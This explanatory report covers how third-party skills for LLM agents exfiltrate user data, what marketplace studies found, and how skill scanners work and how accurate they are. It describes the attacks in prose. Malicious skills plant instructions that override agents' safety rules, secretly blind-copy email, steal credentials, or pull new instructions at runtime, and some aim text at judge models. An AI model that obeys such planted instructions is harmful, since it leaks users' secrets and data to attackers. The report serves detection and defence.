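# Detecting and disclosing data exfiltration by third-party skills in LLM agents

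## What agent skills are and how data can leave through them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by reading files, running commands or sending messages. A skill is an installable package of instructions, often with scripts, that prepares an agent for a particular kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have since adopted the format, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex. Community marketplaces now carry hundreds of thousands of skills, and the major marketplaces require no security review before a skill is published.

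A skill usually runs with whatever access the agent has, so a skill written by a stranger can exfiltrate the user's data. Exfiltration means sending data to a recipient the user did not authorise, whether or not the skill's author intended harm. It is hard to detect because many well-behaved skills also have to send data off the user's machine. For example, a skill that edits photographs through an online service has to upload them. People who build scanners (tools that inspect a skill and report whether it looks risky) or design the screens on which agents ask for permission therefore have to distinguish harmful transfers from useful ones.

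### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

A skill is a folder whose only required file, according to Agent Skills' *Specification*, is SKILL.md. This file begins with a short metadata header containing a name and a description of up to 1,024 characters, followed by instructions in free-form text. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

Agents load all this in three steps, because a model can work on only a limited amount of text at once (its context window) and a user may have many skills installed. Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, a documentation page, walks through the steps with a skill for PDF files:

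1. At startup the agent loads only the name and description of each skill, at a cost of about 100 tokens (word fragments) apiece.
2. When the user asks for a summary of a PDF, the model matches the request to the description and runs a command that prints SKILL.md. The full instructions, normally under 5,000 tokens, enter the context window.
3. The agent opens the other files and runs the scripts only as the task requires. For a summary it leaves the form-filling guide unread.

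The third step matters most for data leaving the machine. When the agent runs a script, only the script's output enters the context window, not its code. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes this as an advantage, because the agent can extract a form's fields without loading either the script or the PDF. But Li and colleagues point out that a script can read files and open network connections that the agent has no way to observe. If a script uploaded the PDF and then printed "Validation passed", the model would receive the same output as from a script that had only validated the file. The agent could read the code first, but the loading procedure does not require it to.

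Data can also leave without a script, because a skill's instructions can direct the agent to send it. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real skill called deep-work, whose declared purpose is to track sessions of concentrated work locally and draw a heat map of them. Its instructions also direct the agent to send the report to an outside recipient on Telegram, and to collect host identifiers, network settings and command history for transmission. A user who asked for the heat map would get it, and might never learn that the agent had also been told to send data out.

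### Skills and MCP servers

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside systems. Anthropic's *Extending Claude’s capabilities with skills and MCP servers* (2025) distinguishes these servers, which provide access, from skills, which provide procedures. For example, an MCP server for Notion, a note-keeping service, lets the agent search a team's pages. A meeting-preparation skill gives the agent instructions on which pages to search and how to lay out the resulting document.

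Skills and MCP servers also differ in where a data transfer can be checked. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an MCP server may run on the user's computer or remotely, and that in both cases the agent's own software mediates the calls. Each call names a tool and fills in defined parameters, so the agent's software can inspect the call or show it to the user before sending it. A script inside a skill can bypass this check by opening its own network connection. The check does not make MCP servers safe, since a server receives whatever the agent passes to it. A skill can also direct the agent to use servers that the user connected earlier for another purpose, so data can leave through a connection the user already trusts.

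The distinction between the two has been less clear since 13 September 2026, when a working group of the Model Context Protocol project finalised an extension that lets a server deliver skills. Someone who connects a server for its tools may now also receive instructions written by a stranger. While the extension was still a proposal, Jones (2026), in *Skills Over MCP*, described a design in which the server publishes the skill's files as read-only resources and the agent fetches SKILL.md when a task needs it. Jones's open questions included whether the agent's software should trust such a skill automatically and whether users should see where it came from.

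### Why a skill has the agent's own access

Skills work only where the model has a file system and can execute commands. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP*, calls this dependency their biggest difference from earlier extension mechanisms. Skills share the agent's environment because the format doesn't provide a separate, more restricted one for each skill. The agent follows a skill's instructions with its own tools and runs the skill's scripts where it runs everything else. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, rated code inside skills a critical threat in an analysis of the agent OpenClaw, because that code runs with the agent's permissions. OpenClaw's own guidance is to treat third-party skills as untrusted code.

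Li and colleagues express the problem with two sets. Let *A* be every action available to the agent, including file operations, network calls and starting other programs. Let *D* be the actions that a particular skill declares in its description and header. A user who installs the skill has read, at best, *D* and the instructions as they stood that day, but grants the skill all of *A*. The skill can therefore also take any action in *A* \ *D*, the set of available actions it did not declare. For a PDF skill on a programmer's laptop, *D* might be "read PDFs, write text files", while *A* \ *D* includes reading the programmer's login keys and contacting any server on the internet. The approval carries over to later sessions and still applies if the skill's author changes it after installation.

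The header's optional allowed-tools field is a weak remedy. The specification marks it as experimental and describes its contents as tools "pre-approved to run", which suggests that the field lets the agent use those tools without asking the user, more than it stops the agent from using others. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies the field when it authorises tools, but Anthropic's kit for building other agents ignores it.

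How much *A* contains depends on the product, so the same skill can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the computer. Claude Code offers isolation modes that restrict access to files and the network, but these are optional. Through the Claude API, the service that developers call from their own software, skills run in an isolated container with no network access. On claude.ai, network access depends on the settings that users and administrators choose.

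Whoever obtains a credential can often use it to reach much more data. When a user gives OpenClaw a key for a skill, OpenClaw puts it in the main process's environment (a set of named values that running programs can read) and restores the original environment when the agent's run ends. During the run, the key is outside the sandbox. OpenClaw warns users to keep such secrets out of prompts and logs.

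### Sources, sinks and data flows

In security analysis, a source is a place where a program or agent reads data, such as a file, a mailbox or an environment variable. A sink is a point where data leaves the user's control, such as a web request or an outgoing message. A data flow is the path from a source to a sink.

OpenClaw's documentation includes an example skill, image-lab, that generates or edits images through an outside provider and needs the provider's API key. Suppose the skill does this with a script, and a user asks the agent to brighten a holiday photograph. The agent matches the request to the skill's description, reads the instructions and starts the script. The script reads from two sources, taking the photograph from the disk and the key from the environment. It sends both in a single web request to the provider, which is the sink. The provider returns the brightened picture,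 and the script saves it.

The image-lab script sends two sensitive items off the machine, the photograph and the key, and both transfers are legitimate. The user wanted the photograph edited, and the provider issued the key and needs it to identify the account. A simple scanner would still flag the script. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a scanner inside OpenClaw that checks code line by line, and one of its rules looks for code that reads environment values in combination with network activity. The image-lab script matches that rule, as would a script that steals keys.

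A data flow in a skill can begin in an English sentence and end in a Python function. Wu and colleagues therefore record every step in the same form, listing its source (instruction or code), its operation, and the object it acts on. "Sync the report to the incident endpoint" becomes (instruction, send, report). They then link the steps, including where an instruction starts a script and where the script returns a result, so that an analyst can follow data between the instructions and the code.

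### Four transfers that can look the same

Wu and colleagues also give the example of a skill that analyses a code repository and sends its report to a configured address. To extend their example, suppose the report lists risky code changes and details of the computer's setup, and the script always sends exactly this report to this address. At least four situations could explain the request.

The user may have asked for the data to be sent. For example, a programmer might ask for an analysis that takes the computer's setup into account, and for the report to be sent to the team's server. In that case, all the data in the outgoing request belongs there.

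In another case, the programmer asked for only a list of risky changes to be sent to the team, but the team also received details of the computer. This is over-exposure, which means sending a recipient more data than the user intended and the task requires. It falls outside the definition of exfiltration because the user authorised the recipient, but it can do comparable damage if the extra data includes a password. Wu and colleagues use a related but broader term, over-collection, which also covers reading sensitive data the task did not require.

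In a third situation, the user wanted a summary on screen and nothing sent anywhere. The skill's developer had built the reporting step for personal use, set it to send data to their own server, and published the skill without removing that step. This careless leakage counts as exfiltration even though nobody meant any harm.

The fourth is deliberate theft. The user again wanted only a summary on screen, but the publisher wrote the skill as bait and set up the address to collect other people's data. Li and colleagues cite a campaign that ran throughout July 2026 and stole login keys, cloud credentials and similar tokens from developers' machines. It passed 1.7 million installations before it was disrupted. *ClawdPwned*, a paper on the public registry of OpenClaw skills, notes that a malicious skill could also take credit card numbers and cryptocurrency wallets.

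The request could be identical in all four situations. They differ in what the user asked for, who controls the address and what the author intended, and the request contains none of these facts. (The theory of contextual integrity, on which a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its setting, makes a similar point about privacy in general.) A tool that watches only network traffic therefore cannot tell the four apart, however good its rules are. The author's intention is the hardest of the missing facts to recover. The deep-work skill could be theft or a developer's leftover feature, and its behaviour alone does not show which. The difference hardly matters to the user, whose data has gone either way, and Wu and colleagues count both. It matters more to a marketplace, because a careless developer can fix the skill but a thief will publish another.

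### Measuring a scanner's accuracy

Because scanners have to guess at facts they cannot observe, they make mistakes in both directions, and researchers summarise the mistakes with a few standard measures. Wu and colleagues tested existing tools on 200 skills that they had labelled by hand. Half contained an over-privileged action, meaning one that the user's current request does not authorise or does not need. One of the tools, Skill Scanner, produced these counts:

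| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 over-privileged skills | 81 (true positives) | 19 (false negatives) |
| 100 benign skills | 26 (false positives) | 74 (true negatives) |

Precision is the share of flagged skills that were actually bad, 81 out of 107, or 75.7%. Recall is the share of bad skills that the tool flagged, 81 out of 100, or 81%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign skills that it flagged, 26%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 78.3%. These numbers are a little unfair to Skill Scanner, because Wu and colleagues describe the existing tools as mainly detectors of malicious skills, and a skill can be over-privileged without being malicious.

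F1 scores need careful interpretation because they don't count true negatives. A tool that flagged all 200 skills would have 100% recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of 66.7%. Four of the six existing tools in the comparison scored lower.

Precision also depends on how common bad skills are. Half of the test set was over-privileged, whereas Wu and colleagues confirmed over-privileged behaviour in roughly a tenth of 68,312 marketplace skills. If Skill Scanner had the same error rates on 1,000 skills, 100 of them over-privileged, it would catch 81 of those and wrongly flag 234 of the other 900. Its precision would fall from 76% to about 26%.

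## What studies of skill marketplaces have found

A scanner's precision depends on how common malicious skills are, and published estimates differ about a hundredfold. In early 2026, three security companies examined ClawHub, the public registry of OpenClaw skills, and reported that roughly 2%, 12% and 17% of the skills were malicious. A larger study of two other marketplaces confirmed 0.16% of skills as malicious. Much of the gap arises because the teams counted different things and confirmed cases differently. Mass uploads by a few publishers probably account for much of the rest.

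### Skills that researchers confirmed as malicious

The lowest of the three ClawHub figures comes from Snyk, which scanned 3,984 skills in early February. Its scanner combined fixed rules with language models and raised at least one critical flag on 534 skills (13.4%), for hidden or deceptive instructions, malicious code or suspicious downloads. The researchers then read flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 as malicious (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, *Technical Report*, 2026). Their definition covered credential theft, backdoors and data exfiltration, among other harms. Two of the 76 took no directly harmful action but tried to override the agent's safety rules. The team did not have time to read every flagged skill, so 76 (1.9% of the sample) is a minimum.

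Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, started from 98,380 skills that two community marketplaces listed in January 2026, and they demanded stronger evidence. A skill counted as malicious only if it showed a harmful behaviour, such as stealing credentials or sending sensitive data outside, and if its construction pointed to deliberate abuse rather than a bug. The team narrowed the sample in three steps:

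1. Pattern-matching on code and text, together with a language model that read the instructions, flagged 4,287 skills.
2. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated container stocked with fake keys and monitored its network traffic, files and system calls. In 762 cases they saw something suspicious, such as a fake key going to an outside address.
3. Two researchers independently compared what each of the 762 did with what its documentation promised. They agreed that 157 were malicious.

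Most of the 605 skills that dropped out at the last step were harmless tools for security work, such as credential managers.

The 157 make up 0.16% of the sample, but the true number is higher by an unknown amount, because each run lasted at most 60 seconds. The team re-examined 413 of the flagged skills it had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold and 93.2% contained triggers the test had not set off. If the same rate held for all the unconfirmed candidates, the missed attacks would add about 80 skills. If a tenth of the skills with dormant triggers were malicious too, the total would be around 620.

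The same paper reports 632 vulnerabilities, all in the 157 malicious skills, for an average of four per skill. Each vulnerability is one instance of a harmful technique, such as collecting keys or overriding the user's instructions. Only 90 of the 157 skills contained a technique for sending data out.

Liu and colleagues sort most of the 157 malicious skills into two types. They classify 110 as data thieves, which download and run outside code, typically to collect and exfiltrate credentials. Another 16 are agent hijackers, which use instructions to override the agent's safety rules and are designed more for control than theft. Hijacking can still leak data, however. One skill contained instructions to blind-copy emails to an attacker without telling the user.

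A single actor was behind 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). These skills impersonated 85 brands, shared 26 identical lines and included a claim that users' credentials were "never transmitted". Almost all of them combined credential collection with downloaded code, so at least 75 of the 110 skills that stole data came from this actor. The sample is therefore weak evidence that attackers in general prefer theft to hijacking.

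VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) uses a different kind of sample, 35,878 skills submitted to its malware-checking service. People often submit a file because they already suspect it, so the malicious share of such a sample would be a poor guide to the share in a marketplace. In February, VirusTotal (2026) had added an analysis in which a language model reads the whole package and summarises what the skill does, including any access to sensitive data, whatever its description says.

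### The ClawHavoc campaign

Koi's *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company, ran the audit with help from his OpenClaw agent and validated every finding. The audit found 341 malicious skills (12%), 335 of which appeared to belong to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

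The ClawHavoc skills had professional-looking documentation that listed a prerequisite that was actually malware. On Macs, it installed Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer copies saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram chats and login keys. The publishers chose disguises with a wide or wealthy audience. Of the skills, 111 posed as cryptocurrency tools, 57 posed as YouTube utilities, and 29 had names close to ClawHub's own.

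In these skills, the code that read and sent data was in the downloaded program, outside the skill's own files. Koi lists only one of the 341 under credential exfiltration by the skill itself, a weather tool that read the agent's settings file and posted the contents to a web address. A count of malicious skills therefore doesn't measure how many skills send data themselves.

The campaign was also fast. OpenSourceMalware's *malicious clawhub skills target openclaw users* dates a first group of 28 malicious skills to 27–29 January and a second group of 386 to 31 January–2 February, all connected to the same control server. The two audits disagree somewhat on the number, but both suggest that the skills were uploaded in bulk over a few days, so a snapshot from mid-January would have missed the campaign.

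By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen to just under 8%. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined 66,157 ClawHub skills from 20 April. Its analysis picked out 2,473 candidates, and the researchers confirmed 627 as malicious through test runs and manual review, or 0.9% of all the skills examined. A small number of publishers were again responsible for most of them. The researchers could still identify only 23 of the 627 in later registry records. ClawHub's malicious share seems to have dropped a good deal between February and April, although some of the drop may come from differences in the two teams' methods. Attackers continued to target OpenClaw users. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a report that the security company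 Acronis published in November.

### Careless leakage of credentials

In the one study that measured both, developers leaked secrets by accident far more often than thieves published skills. For *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 skills, a tenth of the 170,226 on the marketplace SkillsMP. They defined a leak as the exposure of a password, key or similar secret to any recipient or channel that the skill neither declares nor needs for its stated function.

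The team searched the skills' text and code for signs of credential handling and found 3,156 candidates. It ran these in Claude Code with fake credentials, both in ordinary use and with a malicious instruction planted in the content the skill processed. Three researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously. They classed 907 as benign because those skills sent credentials only to destinations they had declared and needed. The other 520 (3.1% of the sample) contained 1,708 separate issues, which the researchers attributed to carelessness in 437 of the skills and to malice in 83.

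The most common mistake was a leftover debug line, which a developer adds to print a program's internal values while testing it. One skill for Google Workspace, for example, printed the tokens that give access to a user's account. On a developer's own screen such a line does little harm. In an agent, the secret travels further:

1. The user asks for something that needs the skill, and the agent runs the script.
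2. The script signs in to the user's account and prints the token as ordinary text.
3. The agent's software captures everything the script prints and places it in the model's context window, as it would any other result.
4. The token is now part of the conversation. If the model runs on a company's servers, the token goes there too. The model can repeat it in an answer or pass it to another tool, and a malicious instruction on a web page could induce the model to do so.

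Chen and colleagues attribute 73.5% of vulnerabilities to this kind of exposure, which is 1,007 of the 1,371 issues caused by carelessness. The share is 59% of all 1,708 issues, including malicious ones.

Whether a printed token counts as exfiltration depends on where it goes next. If it goes to the model's provider, the user chose that provider but probably did not mean to give it a password. Chen and colleagues found that only 68 of the 520 skills actively sent credentials to attackers' addresses. Another 107 skills had secrets written directly into their files. In the paper's examples, these secrets belonged to the developer, so the first victim of such a leak may be the person who published the skill.

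The study also reports that 397 of the 520 skills (76.3%) required reading text and code together. For example, weather-data-fetcher is described as a weather forecast tool, but its code reads the user's credentials file and sends the contents to an outside address. The code alone shows the transfer, but a reader needs the description to see that the skill has no reason to make it.

Chen and colleagues conclude that neither text nor code alone reveals such cases, but their pipeline supports a weaker claim. Their code analysis picked out all but 198 of the 3,156 candidates, so it must have flagged at least 322 of the 520 leaking skills. Reading the text and code together seems to have mattered most for deciding which flagged transfers were legitimate.

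### Skills that changed after publication

The theft campaign of July 2026 that Li and colleagues cite began with harmless skills. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces it to an account called karli-paperclip, which imitated Paperclip, a popular AI tool. On 2 July the account's owner copied Paperclip's entire public repository, including its skills. By 5 July the copies were on skills.sh, identical to the originals, and one had 2,264 installs.

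On 11 July the attacker added a harmful setup guide to the skills. An agent that followed it would download a program that searched more than 100 file locations for secrets and sent what it found to the attacker. That same day the leading skill ranked eighth on the marketplace's trending list, and the marketplace listed a combined 46,600 installs for six of the skills. Zenity noticed the campaign on 1 August. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

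The campaign's total of 1.7 million installs includes repeat installs by the same user and downloads from before 11 July, so it is not a count of victims. Zenity does not know how many people lost data.

A scanner that checked the skill files on 5 July would have correctly passed them, but its verdict would have applied only to that day's files. When the files later changed, the name stayed the same and kept its installs and reputation. A check on the publisher might have worked better, since the account was imitating an established project. The same attacker also published two infected packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python code. Defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned malicious.

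Scanning every new version would have given defenders a chance to catch the change on 11 July, but it requires a lot of scanning. ESET's *security in ai agent platforms* reports that 28% of the more than 60,000 skills the company had scanned were updates of existing ones. A harmful update can also be very small. ESET describes a skill that rates video quality and needs the user's key for an online service, and notes that the skill's author could later send that key elsewhere.

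Even checking every version of a skill fails when the skill fetches its instructions from the internet while it runs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills do this. One example, a skill for the website Moltbook, has the agent regularly download new instructions, so the site's operator could change the behaviour of every user's agent without publishing anything on a marketplace.

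Removing a skill from a marketplace doesn't delete the copies people have already made. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports Zenity's warning that users must delete the installed skills themselves. Chen and colleagues found the same problem with carelessly leaked secrets, which remained in more than 50 independent copies after developers had removed them from their repositories.

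### Why the prevalence figures differ

Each row of the table gives one count, and several studies produced more than one.

| Study | Marketplace and date | What the researchers counted | Skills | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Mostly ClawHub, February 2026 | Critical scanner flag | 534 of 3,984 | 13.4% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Same | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% |
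| Koi | ClawHub, early February 2026 | Malicious, validated by a researcher | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | ClawHub, April 2026 | Malicious, confirmed by test runs and review | 627 of 66,157 | 0.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and SkillsMP, January 2026 | Suspicious pattern | 4,287 of 98,380 | 4.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | Same | Malicious, confirmed by test runs and review | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |
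| Chen and colleagues | SkillsMP, February 2026 | Leaks credentials, by accident or design | 520 of 17,022 | 3.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | Same | Malicious subset of these | 83 of 17,022 | 0.5% |

A scanner flag means only that a skill resembles something harmful. *SkillsMetric* (2026) scored the SKILL.md files of 138,133 skills and flagged 1.75%, but the highest-scoring ones were mostly legitimate security tools. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which presents a library of 163 skills for researchers, reports 34 critical findings. Of these, 28 came from rules that flag a skill for reading an environment value and contacting the network, as the harmless image-lab skill does. Antivirus companies also distinguish suspicious skills from malicious ones. According to Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, the security company ESET examined 900,000 skills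 in the first half of 2026. By the end of that period, it considered more than 25,000 suspicious and had blocked just over 3,000 as malicious.

A vulnerability is a weakness or a harmful technique, and one skill can contain many, so the number of vulnerabilities says little about the number of bad skills. An honest skill can also be vulnerable. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) argues that researchers should measure an author's intent and a skill's risky capabilities separately, and finds no earlier study that did so across one marketplace. (Over-privilege, which Wu and colleagues found in roughly a tenth of skills, is another separate quantity.)

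Counts of confirmed malicious skills are the strictest measure, and they depend on how much checking the researchers did. Snyk and Koi examined ClawHub within days of each other, but Koi's count is more than four times as high, most likely because Snyk ran out of time to review its flagged skills, while Koi could recognise hundreds of near-identical ones. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, cites an even higher figure from the company Bitdefender, which found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed.

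In the closest available figures for data theft, Liu and colleagues found 90 skills with a technique for sending data out (0.09% of their sample), and Chen and colleagues found 68 that sent credentials to attackers (0.4% of theirs). Both figures are probably too low for their marketplaces, because test runs miss delayed attacks, and neither sample includes ClawHub during a campaign like ClawHavoc. The share of malicious skills is also a poor measure of a user's risk, because people install some skills far more than others. Snyk found no critical flags among the 100 most used skills on skills.sh in February, but malicious skills were trending there five months later.

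## How scanners inspect a skill before installation, and how accurate they are

Marketplaces and security companies scan skills before installation to try to catch bad ones. Scanners use four main methods, often in combination. They compare files with known malware, search text and code for risky patterns, trace data through scripts, or have a language model assess the whole package. All four run before the user has given the agent a task, so they can't take into account whether the user will want a particular data transfer.

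Three products illustrate the methods. VirusTotal combines the verdicts of about 70 antivirus engines, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). In February 2026, it extended its language-model analysis to OpenClaw skill packages. Cisco's Skill Scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector are open-source tools that each combine several methods.

### Known-malware signatures

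A signature is an identifying feature of known malware, such as a sequence of bytes. The simplest kind is a hash, a short value computed from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so a service can recognise a file without analysing it again.

ClawHub's scanning starts with a hash. According to OpenClaw, each new skill goes through these steps:

1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into a ZIP archive, always in the same way, and computes the archive's hash.
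2. It looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal's language model has already judged the same archive, ClawHub reuses that verdict.
3. Otherwise, ClawHub uploads the archive for a fresh scan, which includes the language model's analysis.
4. ClawHub approves the skill if the model's verdict is benign, adds a warning if it is suspicious, and blocks downloads if it is malicious.

ClawHub repeats the scan every day for all active skills, because a harmless skill can turn malicious later.

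VirusTotal reports which antivirus engines flagged a file and what proportion of them did. A signature match with known malware is usually strong evidence, because someone has analysed that particular program. But signatures miss new malware, harmful instructions in plain English, and programs that the skill downloads later.

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a skill called Yahoo Finance, whose package contained almost no code and was not flagged by any antivirus engine. Its instructions told users to download and run a program from elsewhere as part of the setup. Several engines recognised the Windows version of that program when they scanned the file itself, but the package didn't contain it. VirusTotal found 314 skills from the same publisher, and its language model classified all of them as malicious.

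### Text and code patterns

A pattern scanner searches a skill's files for wording or code common in attacks. The May 2026 copy of NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* documentation lists 64 patterns in 16 categories. Four patterns directly concern data exfiltration: sending data to outside addresses, collecting secrets from environment variables, searching directories for sensitive files, and transmitting the conversation. Others cover instructions to ignore safety rules, text hidden in comments, and function calls that can execute arbitrary code.

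For each match, SkillSpector reports the file, the line, a severity and an explanation. It then calculates a risk score by adding 50 points for a critical issue, 25 for high, 10 for medium and 5 for low, and multiplying by 1.3 for executable scripts. A score up to 20 means "safe", 21 to 50 means "caution", and anything higher means "do not install".

Suppose image-lab, the skill that edits photographs through an outside provider, matches two of the patterns: sending data to an outside address, which is a medium issue, and collecting an API key, which is a high one. Its score is (10 + 25) × 1.3 = 45.5, or "caution", and a script that stole the key could receive the same score.

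Pattern scanners have no information about a skill's purpose. Koc and colleagues list purpose, what the skill discloses and what the user intends as blind spots of static analysis, meaning any inspection that doesn't run the skill. NVIDIA says SkillSpector may miss patterns in languages other than English and cannot analyse text in images or compiled code.

Pattern scanners also raise many false alarms, because legitimate skills use much of the same vocabulary as attacks. *SkillGate* (2026) tested two tools on 1,650 skill files, 150 of them malicious. Even at each tool's best alert threshold, ClawVet flagged 756 of the 1,500 benign files and SkillScanner flagged 261. Their F1 scores were 0.26 and 0.30, respectively. A tool that flagged every file would have scored 0.17, so the patterns helped only a little.

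A high number of alerts is not much evidence that a skill is malicious either. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tested scanners on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. A large collection of rules for YARA, a common format for malware patterns, produced an average of 106 alerts per benign skill and 60 per malicious one. The medians were almost equal, so a few large benign skills probably account for the difference in the averages. Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor also produced more alerts on benign skills, averaging 11.7 per skill against 6.3 for malicious ones.

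### Data flow in scripts

A pattern scanner can establish that a script reads a secret and contacts the internet, but not that the secret is what the script sends. Taint tracking can. It means marking sensitive data when it is read and following the mark to see where the data ends up. A scanner can do this without running the script, by working through the code's structure:

1. It finds the sources, such as the line where image-lab reads its API key, and marks the variable that receives the value.
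2. It follows the mark through the rest of the code. If the script copies the key into a request header, the header receives the mark too.
3. It checks the sinks. If marked data reaches a web request, the scanner reports the path from source to sink.

Taint tracking removes some false alarms. For example, a script might read the user's language setting to format its output and separately fetch a weather forecast. A rule that matches environment values together with network activity would flag the script, but taint tracking would find no path from the language setting to the network request.

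Image-lab, however, does send its key over the network. SkillSpector has five taint-tracking rules, and it rates the one for credentials that reach a network request as critical. That rule's 50 points would raise image-lab's score to (10 + 25 + 50) × 1.3 = 110.5, above the scale's maximum of 100, and change the recommendation from "caution" to "do not install". The rule would correctly detect that the key is sent, but the recommendation would be wrong. *Scientific Agent Skills*, whose exfiltration alerts mostly came from such cases, describes this as a systematic false positive. The project's maintainers therefore ask readers to check a finding against the skill before acting on it.

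The other weakness is limited coverage. According to Cisco's *Skill Scanner* documentation, one of the tool's analysers traces data through Python files and another through shell pipelines, where each command passes its output to the next. If an instruction in SKILL.md directs the agent to read a file and email it, code analysis alone would not find the data flow, because it runs through the agent rather than a script.

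### A language model as judge

A language model can read a skill's instructions and code together and compare its claims with its behaviour. In principle, this can detect skills like weather-data-fetcher, which promises forecasts but uploads the user's credentials. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* recommends the method for finding such mismatches, vague descriptions of when a skill should run, and subtle policy problems.

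The three products use the model differently. In SkillSpector, it is an optional second stage that reviews the pattern and data-flow findings in context, discards false alarms and writes explanations. NVIDIA puts the resulting precision at about 87%. Cisco's tool can run the model several times and keep only the findings that appear in a majority of runs. VirusTotal's model summarises the package's behaviour, and in the Yahoo Finance case its summary included the instruction to download and run outside code.

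How well a model performs depends a good deal on its task. The scanner in *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate verifier model a suspected problem and excerpts from the files. The verifier has to confirm three things. First, the behaviour must occur at the cited place as a working part of the skill and not, for instance, as a quoted example. Second, content that the user doesn't control, such as a web page, must be able to influence the agent's actions, the code it runs or where it sends data. Third, the result must exceed what the user authorised. The verifier must quote evidence for each answer, and ordinary software then checks that the quotations appear in the files. In tests, this verification step cut the false-positive rate from 33.5% to 4.6%, while the scanner still caught 96% of the bad skills.

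*SkillAudit*, a system described in *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026), has Claude Sonnet 4.6 check each package for 21 kinds of risk. On 29 packages with planted risks, the model found 96% of the medium-severity risks and 97% of the high-severity risks. Planted risks may be easier to find than real ones. The paper also distinguishes between a risk that exists in the files and one that an agent would act on, since some agents refuse harmful instructions. A judge that only reads the package can establish that a risk exists, but a test run is needed to establish whether an agent would act on it.

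Adding a language model can also make a scanner worse. When Truong-Le and colleagues switched on the language model in Cisco's scanner, it flagged 40 of the 60 benign skills, up from 33, and caught 68 of the 80 malicious ones, down from 73. They used Qwen3:8B, a small model that fits on one computer, so a stronger model might well have done better. They also used a different rule for turning findings into a verdict. *SkillGate* tested a pattern scanner with a language model added and attributed its shortfall to how the scanner combined the two, because the pattern scanner's severity threshold still limited the model's verdict.

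A model judge cannot inspect code that the skill downloads later. It also reads text written by the skill's developer, who may include instructions meant for the judge. NVIDIA's prompt contains protections against this. Gandhi and colleagues tell their verifier to treat the excerpts as untrusted data, and they give it no tools.

### How often scanners agree

Because the methods cover different parts of a skill, their results often conflict. Koc and colleagues, of the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared three scanners on the latest versions of 67,453 public ClawHub skills as of 31 May 2026. VirusTotal flagged 7.8% of the skills, a static pattern scanner 6.6%, and SkillSpector 48.7%. A SkillSpector flag is only an advisory that the skill has risky properties.

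One measure of agreement between two scanners is their overlap, or Jaccard similarity, which is the number of skills both flagged divided by the number at least one flagged. The static scanner and SkillSpector both flagged 3,511 skills, and at least one of them flagged 33,779, so their overlap is 10.4%, the highest of the three pairs.

Overlap ignores the skills that neither scanner flagged, and it doesn't show how much agreement would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa takes account of both:

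κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of skills on which the two scanners gave the same result, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged skills at random at its usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The static scanner and SkillSpector gave the same result for 55.1% of skills, compared with 51.1% expected by chance, so their kappa is 0.082, again the highest of the three pairs.

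These two figures somewhat overstate the disagreement. SkillSpector flagged more than seven times as many skills as the static scanner, so even if it had flagged all of the static scanner's positives, their overlap would have been only 13.5% and kappa about 0.14. It actually flagged 79% of them. VirusTotal and the static scanner are a fairer comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills. Their overlap was only 6.5% and kappa was 0.054, which is strong evidence that they detect different things.

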